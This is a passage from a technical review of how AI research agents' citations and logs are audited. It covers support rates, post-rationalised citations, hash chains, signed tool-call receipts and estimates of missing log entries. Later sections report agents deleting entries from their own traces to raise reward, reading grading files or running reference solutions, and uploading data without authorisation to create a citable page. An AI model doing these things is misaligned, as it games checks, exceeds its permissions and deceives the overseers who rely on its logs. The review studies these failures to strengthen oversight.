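| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its context more easily mixes up which fact came from which page.

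That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent with 150 calls can write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. With two calls, it may write only a few general sentences that almost any relevant page would back. A better test would give the agent the same claims to support at every depth. The two models also behave very differently. More than half of GPT-5.4's total drop occurs between 2 and 10 calls, and the model then barely changes until 150, so a single "overload" curve doesn't describe both. A long list of retrieved pages is no reason for an auditor to check fewer citations.

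### Comparing what an answer cites with what supports it

An agent that cites the wrong source may still have the right one elsewhere in its source list. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this error from a lack of evidence by using two grids, both with a row per statement and a column per source. The citation matrix marks which sources the answer cites for each statement. The factual-support matrix marks which sources a model judge found to support it, whether or not the answer cites them.

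Their worked example has seven statements and five sources. The answer makes seven citations, and four of them match a tick in the support matrix, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The matrix has ten ticks, so citation thoroughness is 4/10. One of the six statements relevant to the question has no tick in its row, so 1/6 of the relevant statements are unsupported by any listed source.

Thoroughness is easy to confuse with citation recall. If three sources each prove a statement and the agent cites one, the statement counts as fully supported under recall, but the thoroughness score is only one out of three. A low thoroughness score can just mean that the agent left out redundant citations.

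In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. These are the results for five research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search:

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
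| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

The definitions are more useful than the ranking. Perplexity's agent averaged about six citations per answer, of which 58%, or three or four, were accurate. Yet according to the first column, fewer than one in five answers contained even one supported relevant statement. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the paper's text. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ones in a sample of 100.

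About 15% of addresses returned an error, often because of a paywall, and the researchers dropped those sources from the calculation. That is fair for citation accuracy, since the citation is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. But if a paywalled article was a statement's only support, the statement counts as unsupported. An auditor should mark such a statement "unverified" instead.

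### Accurate citations to unsuitable sources

A citation can pass every test so far and still mislead. Suppose an agent recommends a dose of fish oil, cites a supplement seller's blog, and reports the blog accurately. The link works, the page is relevant and it supports the claim, but it is a poor source for medical advice. *Verified Misguidance* measures this problem alongside ordinary misreporting. Its researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, to ten models with web search. They scored 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 on three scales, and counted 2 or less as a failure:

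| Scale | What it measures | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the sentence reflects the source | 30.6% |
| Suitability | Whether this type of source is credible for the subject | 27.1% |
| Alignment | Whether the source's purpose fits the question, so that an advertisement doesn't answer a factual query | 5.1% |

No model did well on both main scales, which measured how suitable its sources were and how faithfully it reported them. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but it misreported them in 42.3% of citations. Claude Haiku misreported its sources in only 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, and nearly a third were blogs or social media. In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so a reader who saw only the answers couldn't have known how much their citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the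 US National Institutes of Health and reported it faithfully, while the models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs and misreported them in 80–100% of citations.

Models from the same provider had similar results, and differences between providers accounted for 88–96% of the variation. The paper attributes much of this to the search engine behind each model. That is plausible for suitability, because a model can cite only what its search returns, but the search engine explains less about fidelity. Two Perplexity models share a search engine, yet the one with extended reasoning misreported 18.0% of its sources and the other 34.1%.

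Small error rates add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet failed on fidelity in 13.1% of citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such failure. Counting all three scales, between 71% and 96% of each model's answers had at least one bad citation. The upper figure appears in the paper's abstract as "up to 96% of users", but it is a percentage of answers.

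The researchers also call their rates lower bounds, because they could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses and the missing pages were mostly on forums. That reasoning holds for suitability, since forum posts score badly on many subjects, but not for fidelity, because nobody knows whether the models misreported the missing pages. In this study, the model that relied heavily on blogs was also the most faithful.

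An audit record needs separate columns for suitability and support. If auditors combined the two, they would mark an accurate quotation from a blog as "unsupported", and whoever corrected the log would look for a misquotation that isn't there.

### Support rates from the second half of 2026

Newer measurements still show more working links than supported claims. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues found citation recall of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, the three open-source research systems in which they traced errors to individual agents. The low scores have different causes. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents, a fault in how the system tracks sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, repeatedly cited sources for statistics it had invented. These rates come from 20 questions,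 and AI-Q scored 64.5% on a larger set of 50, so differences of a few points mean little.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, from September 2026, checked whether commercial chatbots' claims were supported by the citation next to the claim, by other citations in the answer, or by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The adjacent citation supported 30–46% of claims, depending on the platform. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only in uncited search results. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the search returned, and those claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

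Many failed citations are therefore repairable. If the adjacent source doesn't support a claim, the auditor should search the rest of the transcript before telling the buyer to drop the claim. The auditor still labels the original citation "unsupported", because it sends the reader to the wrong page, but can note in the record that a better source was available.

### Several sources, partial support and disagreement

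Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total. The evidence lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

If each of the three times came from a different page, no single page would support the total, and a judge that checked the pages one at a time could reject all three. DeepTRACE's matrices have this weakness because each cell compares a statement with one source. Liu and colleagues avoid it by asking whether the citations together prove the statement. The auditor should also check that the sources are compatible. If one page gave the length of an extended edition, every number would be accurate but the total would still be wrong.

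Raters disagree most about partial support. The freezer's warranty page lists five years for the compressor and two for everything else, so it supports part of the claim "five-year warranty", and careful people could label it differently. In *SimInter* (2026), three raters each judged 105 claims. In 32% of the comparisons between two raters, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported", but they almost never disagreed about whether a source contradicted a claim. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 among three raters on a three-way label, which is good but far from unanimous agreement.

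Model judges can apply the same label differently from people. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a model labelled 40 of 100 claims "partial", while two human annotators using the same definitions gave that label to 10 and 3. Counting "partial" as a pass instead of a failure could therefore raise a report's headline pass rate by 40 percentage points with the model's labels, but by only 3 with one annotator's. Auditors should report partial cases separately.

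Splitting sentences into smaller claims removes some cases of partial support, but it also changes the support rate. If a sentence contains four facts and the source backs three, the rate is 0% when counting whole sentences and 75% when counting facts. Liu and colleagues counted sentences, while many later studies count single claims, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

It also helps to record how a claim departs from its source. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes errors including a wrong name or entity, a wrong number, a reversed meaning, an over-generalisation and a complete lack of evidence. A second checker can test "the source has 14,000 hours, not 40,000" in a minute, but if the note is only "unsupported", they have to read the whole report.

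### Pages that changed after the agent read them

Most of these audits fetched the cited pages after the agents had written their answers. A page that changes in between can make an accurate claim look false, or a false one look accurate.

In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) distinguish link rot, where a link stops working, from content drift, where the page changes but still looks normal to the reader. They took about a million web references from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012 and looked for archived copies that showed each page as it was around the time of publication. They found such copies for only about 30%. Where they could compare a copy with the live page, the text had changed in over 75% of cases.

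Some apparent drift is really a failed download. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 4,795 pages from an earlier data set of cited claims that experts had judged at least partly supported. About half returned status 200, the code for success, but by automatic labelling 23% of those responses lacked the page's main content and instead contained something like a robot test, a block notice, or an empty frame that a browser would have filled in. When Zhang treated every 200 as a real page, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have drifted. Excluding the unusable responses lowered the figure to 5.8%. A model judge given a robot test instead of the endurance report will find no running hours in it and may wrongly conclude that the agent misreported the source.

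This rate is far below the 75% that Jones and colleagues found, but they compared the text of whole pages over many years, and a page can change a great deal without losing the sentence that a claim depends on. Checksums, which are short codes computed from a text that change if the text does, have the same limitation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses them to detect whether cited pages changed between daily samples, but a new checksum could mean a different price or only a typing error in the footer.

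The solution is for the harness to save the text the agent received from each source, along with the address, the time and a checksum. An auditor can then use the saved text to judge whether the source supports the claim, and the live page to check whether the information is still current. Hirsch and colleagues checked claims against the documents in the run's log instead of downloading them again, which also avoided paywalls and differences between download tools.

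Even an unchanged document can go out of date if its publisher replaces it, as happens with guidelines and technical standards. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether model judges notice when an answer cites a replaced internet standard. With a correct list of replacements, the judges caught nearly every case. The researchers then deleted 24 of the replacements from the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 when it had only the texts, but one when it also had the incomplete list. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. When told that the list was incomplete, or that nobody had verified it, these three models caught most of the cases the list had caused them to miss. They also went back to wrongly flagging older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

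## Did the cited source influence the agent's answer?

Someone asks an agent for the capital of Germany. The agent searches, opens a page that gives the capital as Berlin, answers "Berlin" and cites the page. This citation passes every check so far, because the page exists, the agent opened it before answering, and the page supports the claim. But the model had learned the answer in training and would probably have written "Berlin" whatever the search returned.

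Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the claim also depended on the source. If a model answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Post-rationalisation can also produce wrong citations, for example if the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" is on it. A reader can catch that error by opening the page, but a correct post-rationalised citation is harder to catch because a model that had used the page would have written the same thing.

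### A definition based on cause and effect

Under the definition that Wallat and colleagues propose, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one that the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The first two are close to the earlier checks on access and support. For the third, they give two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else, such as another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

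They tested the second consequence on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different document.
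3. The model answered the question again with the doctored document in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the doctored document for that phrase.

The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure measures how often the model cited a doctored document, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that testing one model isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

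### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

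The earlier method counted every citation of a doctored document as an effect of the planted words. But the model might have cited that document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without the planted words:

attributable rate = (share citing the document with the words planted) − (share citing it without them)

The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planted words, 100% of these documents were cited, because the researchers had picked documents that the answer already cited. With planted words, 79–90% appeared somewhere in the new answer's citations, so the attributable rate was negative. Without the control, the 79–90% could have been mistaken for frequent post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the attributable rate was 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues say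 that they looked for citations to the planted phrase, so their 55% would not include citations for other sentences.

For their main measure, Khan and Bhuyan used relevant documents that the model hadn't cited. The control rate for these documents was zero by design, because removing the added words restores the original context, and the same model with the same settings then gives its original answer.

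### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with about 7 billion parameters, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. The training rewarded each agent when its final answer matched a reference answer, and it also rewarded one of them, R-Search, for steps in its search. Because the agents started from Qwen's weights, differences between the four models should come from the training.

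The questions came from four data sets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues, uses web text. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to the doctored document.

| Data set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
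| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is one in eleven. Across all three datasets, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight.

The training brought no detectable improvement. The largest decrease was 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and the only statistically significant change was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a small one could easily have been missed. The reason is probably that the rewards did not depend on citations, so citing the wrong passage did not lower an agent's reward.

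The study was small, with about 500 English questions per data set, one prompt and one base model, which is far smaller than the models behind current commercial agents. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. That made the comparison fair, but the agents had been trained to search repeatedly, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The training might still affect citations when agents search for themselves. The study also cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of further training on search data.

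What a moved citation proves is also debatable. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the doctored passage contains the claim's words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The model may also have got Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong number. But a model that answers from memory and carefully picks the best supporting passage would pass the test. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures how easily matching words can move a citation, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be higher or lower.

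Some evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that the model can decide to cite in parallel with producing the answer, though they found this in one small model answering questions built on a single template.

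### Changing what the source says

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for numbers, mostly dates, that appeared in both an answer and its passages. They replaced the number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false date when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, so it was using the passages. But when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037, the real date, and cited the altered passages.

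The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered from memory in 1.2% of the cases, and the 14-billion version did so in 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. For the four largest of the six models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

The size of the change affects these rates. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so small changes make the test fairer. This model also flagged problems with the altered passages in about a quarter of all cases. For example, it repeated a planted date of 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore* but noted that it might be an error. More capable agents would probably detect more of the changes.

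Abbas and colleagues also report that automated support checks did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. They argue that such checks can't work, because a post-rationalised citation does support its claim. That is true of an ordinary log, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the cited text in the altered passages never contained the date the model had remembered. A checker that compared dates properly should have found the mismatch.

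Altering a source and removing it can give different results. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the answer without any passages for 220 of the claims, so removing the passages might have changed little. But it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220 claims. Similarly, a person who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may still look it up, ready to change their answer if the page gives a different one. They would still answer Berlin without the page, but would change their answer if the page were altered to name another city.

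| Test | What it can show | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove the source** | Whether the agent would have given the same answer without it | Another copy of the information is still in the context |
| **Alter the source** | Whether the agent would have followed the source if it had been different | The agent rejects the new value because it is implausible |
| **Plant words elsewhere** | Whether the citation follows matching words | The planted words make the wrong document look like a fair source |

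### Why the log can't answer the question by itself

A transcript can show that a passage reached the agent before it made the claim, but the transcript would look the same whether the agent relied on the passage or ignored it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) likewise argue, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, that someone reading a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change only the history it receives, and let it continue.

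The transcript sometimes gives a hint. If the agent names the answer in its reasoning or a search query before any page has mentioned it, the answer didn't come from a page. This may be common, since *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of agents' search queries started from ideas in the model's own reasoning. One model, given four attempts and no tools, answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test meant to require difficult web searches.

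Even then, the pages may have mattered as confirmation. When *LiveBrowseComp* had the agents search a collection stripped of all the supporting documents, that model's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The model seems to have abandoned answers it could give without searching because it found no support for them.

Measuring influence requires running the agent again. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from a search agent's run and replayed the run from that point. In one example, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage identified her as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. Without it, the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up. Deleting a later passage about her party changed nothing, because the agent had already read that she was a Republican.

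They report that 35.7% of the documents helped the agent even though each was no use to a model answering from it alone. But on average, deleting a document made almost no difference to their combined score, which covers the answer, the next search and the number of steps. Some of the apparent help may therefore be random variation caused by disturbing the run.

Other copies of the information can also hide a source's influence. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) took 247 agent runs and removed the tool result in which the answer first appeared. The model still favoured the right answer in 242 of them, and in 232 the answer was still present as text elsewhere in the context. Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem when they first altered only the text of passages and left the original dates in the titles. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7%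 to 8.2%.

Cai and Cai also found that missing citations were a bigger problem than decorative ones. In 418 answers that combined several documents, only 1.5% of citations were to passages that didn't matter to the answer, while the model failed to cite 20.7% of the passages that did. The result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, but it is a reason to test uncited sources as well as cited ones.

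A rerun can differ from the original even if nobody changes the history. In tests by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, restored copies of a simulated environment diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at one setting and 20 of 24 at another. The copies had not kept their position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers, so an auditor should rerun both the original and the changed history several times. Suppose an agent recommends the same freezer in 19 of 20 reruns with the original history. If removing the supplier's price page lowers that to 18 of 20, there is no sign that the page influenced the recommendation, but a drop to 6 of 20 would clearly show that it did.

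Testing every source this way takes a lot of computation. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) estimate that testing ten passages once each takes about 11 model runs per question, and they demonstrate their method on a single example. Their system labels a cited source with little measured influence a "hallucinated citation", although the source is real and may support the claim.

### Does an auditor need to know?

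For many purposes, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the source influenced the answer. If the laboratory only wants to know whether the freezer is suitable, a source that supports the claim is enough, as it is with citations from memory. People also recall a fact first and look up a reference afterwards, and a dose is no less correct because the doctor already knew it. The "grounded" label is sufficient here because it requires that the agent accessed the source and that the source supports the claim, but not that it influenced the answer.

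Influence matters when the log is supposed to explain why the agent made a decision. Suppose the agent favours one freezer maker because of its training, and then cites the price, the warranty and the delivery time as its reasons. All three citations could be accurate, but the log would misstate why the agent chose that freezer. A rival supplier that cut its price in response would waste its money. The hospital would also be wrong to expect the agent to choose differently after a price rise.

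In such cases, the auditor should test the decision as well as the claim. The agent may have copied the price from the supplier's page, so that altering the page changes the figure in the log, but it may also recommend the same freezer at any price. The citation would then be faithful for the claim "costs €6,200", but the price would not be a real reason for the purchase. The auditor could rerun the agent with a plausible higher price and see whether the recommendation changes.

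Rerunning the agent to test for influence is worth doing for decisions that somebody may contest, or for a sample of routine decisions. The audit record can have a separate entry for influence, which stays "not tested" unless someone has done the reruns. A citation should be called post-rationalised only if there is evidence that the source made no difference to the answer. It isn't enough that the model could have known the answer already.

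## How far can the log itself be trusted?

In the freezer purchase, the auditor's only evidence that the agent never opened the national guideline was that the transcript contained no fetch of it. If the agent had fetched the guideline but the harness had lost the record, the auditor would have wrongly entered "no" for access. If the agent had also written "I reviewed the guideline", the auditor would have labeled that honest statement a "false access claim".

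Most of the checks described so far depend on three properties of the run's log. Integrity means nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it. Completeness means no entry is missing. Binding means the log connects each claim with the right entry, from the right run and the right version of the source. A log can have any of these properties without the others, and the standard tools protect only integrity.

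### Hash chains and a log that was wrong from the start

A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same value. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 12, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 13. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, but the latest hash would then differ from any copy an outsider already held.

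Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that an entry the software never wrote leaves no gap in a hash chain. An entry that was false when written also passes the chain's check. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28.

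A log can contain false entries even when its operator is honest. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, publishes records of agents that change flight bookings for simulated customers. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) compared the stored list of each agent's actions with the raw log of its tool calls. In 68% of 2,334 records, the list contained actions that the agent had never taken. The grading software had added them when it replayed the reference solution to find out what the database should look like at the end. It uses the same function as the agent, and that function adds every action to the same list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

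The grader's actions usually came at the end of the list, but some were in the middle, so cutting off the end doesn't remove them all. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault and posted a warning, but the archive still contained the faulty lists in early November 2026. An auditor who used one to check an agent's reasons could conclude that the agent had looked up a booking when only the grader had. Each line needed a field stating which program had produced it. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered the lists.

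### Receipts for tool calls

Basu designed a system called NabaOS to catch models that invent tool calls or misreport the results. It works in seven steps:

1. The model requests a tool, such as an email search for messages from Alice.
2. The harness runs the search, which returns three emails.
3. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as the sender and subject, and the time.
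4. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
5. It gives the model the emails and the receipt's identifier.
6. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt identifier and one of Basu's classes of claim.
7. Software looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the receipt's contents.

If the model writes "Alice sent you five emails", the receipt shows a different count. The model has invented the call if it cites a receipt that doesn't exist.

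The paper prints this formula for the signature, where HMAC-SHA256 is a standard method of computing a hash from a text and a secret key together:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

As printed, the signature formula omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that any change to that number would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. An auditor who had kept the original search output could discover the change, because the formula does cover the output's hash. But the checking software takes the count from the receipt, so it would accept a claim of "five emails". Including both fields in the signed text would fix this.

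HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. The receipts therefore protect against forgery by the model but not by the company that runs it. For this reason, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service that receives the call sign the receipt instead.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an error Basu had inserted, with 200 for each type of error.

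| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the search had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A web address that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Because Basu inserted the errors himself, the detection rates measure how well the software catches his edits, and a model's own mistakes may be subtler. The six rates average 87.2%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 91%. The paper also describes the check for invented tool calls as deterministic. A program that looks up a receipt and finds none ought to catch every invented call, but the reported rate is 94.2%.

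The test behind the 78.4% for web addresses fetched each address itself to check whether the page existed and had the content the agent claimed. It did not check whether the agent had opened the page, although the inserted error was an address the agent had never fetched. An agent that described a real page correctly from memory would therefore pass. Where receipts exist, the software can check access directly by looking for a receipt from the fetch.

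### How to notice a missing record

Records go missing through ordinary faults, such as a logging service that restarts at the wrong moment. Agents can also remove them. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and also without being asked when this raised their reward. An auditor can notice a gap only by knowing how many records there should be.

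*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) makes missing records detectable in a batch of runs by fixing the list of expected transactions in advance. The agents in the test simulated sales between a buyer and a seller. Before it began, Zhu and Chang signed a manifest of 30 planned transactions and had outside services timestamp it. Each finished transaction then produced a signed receipt that included the hash of the previous one. When Zhu and Chang withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the checking software compared them with the manifest and returned "inconclusive coverage". This verdict is sensible because a receipt could be missing either because of a crash or because someone hid it.

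Zhu and Chang also tried keeping all 30 receipts but withholding the private evidence behind them, such as how much each buyer valued the goods. The coverage check passed, but the software could no longer confirm the profits and other economic results. A citation log that stored only the hashes of web pages would have the same weakness. An auditor could test whether a saved page matched its hash, but couldn't recover a page that nobody had saved. Storage is hardly an obstacle, because their complete evidence took up 9.9 kilobytes per transaction.

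The method can't reveal a transaction that the operator kept out of the system, and in the test a single operator held all the keys. It also can't be applied directly to tool calls within a run, because nobody can list in advance which pages an agent will open. The harness can instead number the calls as it runs them, so that a log that goes from call 16 to call 18 is visibly missing call 17. The highest number has to be stored separately, because losing the final call would leave no gap.

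Theodoro deals with systems in which no single counter covers every action, because several programs act at once and each log loses records. The proposed solution is capture-recapture, a method of estimating a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose one log contains 80 actions and another 60, with 48 in both. The second log caught 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all actions, then:

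estimated total = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so both missed about eight.

Theodoro tested a version of this method by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the services that forward the logs. A separate ledger held the true number of actions, and the 95% interval around the estimate contained that number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of problems with their records. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 89.7%, just below the 90% target. Treating the agents' own trace as complete never gave the right number.

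The estimate relied on both the logs and a record of the environment's final state. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method can also fail without any warning in its output. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number in only 18.7% of cases, although it was barely wider than before.

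Capture-recapture is of limited use for checking citations because Theodoro counts only actions that change something or send data out. Reading a web page normally does neither, so the estimate doesn't cover missing page fetches. But evidence that a log loses records of any kind is a good reason to change "no" to "unknown" in the access column.

An auditor who has two records of the same run can compare them. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, uses call identifiers to match log files with the session transcript. It treats a tool call that appears in the log files but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

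### What a complete transcript still leaves out

Agents' own reports omit most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,115 sessions, in which agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims about them. On average, their reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. These omissions aren't a fault in themselves, since a report has to be shorter than the transcript, but they mean that a decision log written by the agent can't replace the transcript.

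Even a transcript with every tool call omits a great deal, because it has one entry per command, however much the command does. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded the requests that programs made to the operating system. This record covers every program started, file opened and host contacted, including those started, opened or contacted by scripts that the agent launched.

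One task was to find the invented references in a bibliography. In one run, the transcript contained a single action in which the agent looked up titles in Crossref, a database of publications, and the system record shows that this action made 35 connections to look up seven titles. The agent later launched a script to search Google Scholar. The transcript contains the command and an error message, but the system record shows that the script contacted no host. A program that searched the transcript only for the script's name would have wrongly confirmed a claim such as "I checked Google Scholar". The agent gave the right answer and passed all nine of the task's tests, but it based its answer on odd-looking DOIs and the lack of a close match in Crossref.

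The omissions can be much more serious. Bühler and colleagues constructed an example in which a malicious script uploads the user's private keys and then does the job the user expects, but the transcript records only one successful command. They also examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. In six of these combinations, the agent had read the files used for grading, and in two it had run the reference solution instead of working out the answer.

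In one case from OpenAI's disclosures, which began in September 2026, an agent had already retrieved the correct data locally. It then uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. An auditor who opened that address would find a real page that supported the claim. Only a record of the upload would show that the agent had made the page.

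A system record can't replace the transcript because it doesn't show what reached the model. A script can open 200 files and print one line, and only that line enters the model's context. If the auditor counted all 200 files as accessed, the agent would get credit for reading text it never received. For web traffic, the analysis lists the hosts the agent contacted, not the pages. The auditor should therefore use the transcript to judge access and the system record to find out what the commands in the transcript did.

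### Attaching a claim to the right record

Suppose the maintenance agent assessed pump A on Monday and pump B on Tuesday, and the decision log attaches Monday's citation to Tuesday's claim. Both transcripts are accurate and both endurance tests are real. The citation leads to a real report, and the transcript shows that the agent opened it, but the report is about pump A and the claim is about pump B.

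Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by computing a single hash from everything that belongs together:

joint hash = hash(run, claim, position of the claim, evidence, source version)

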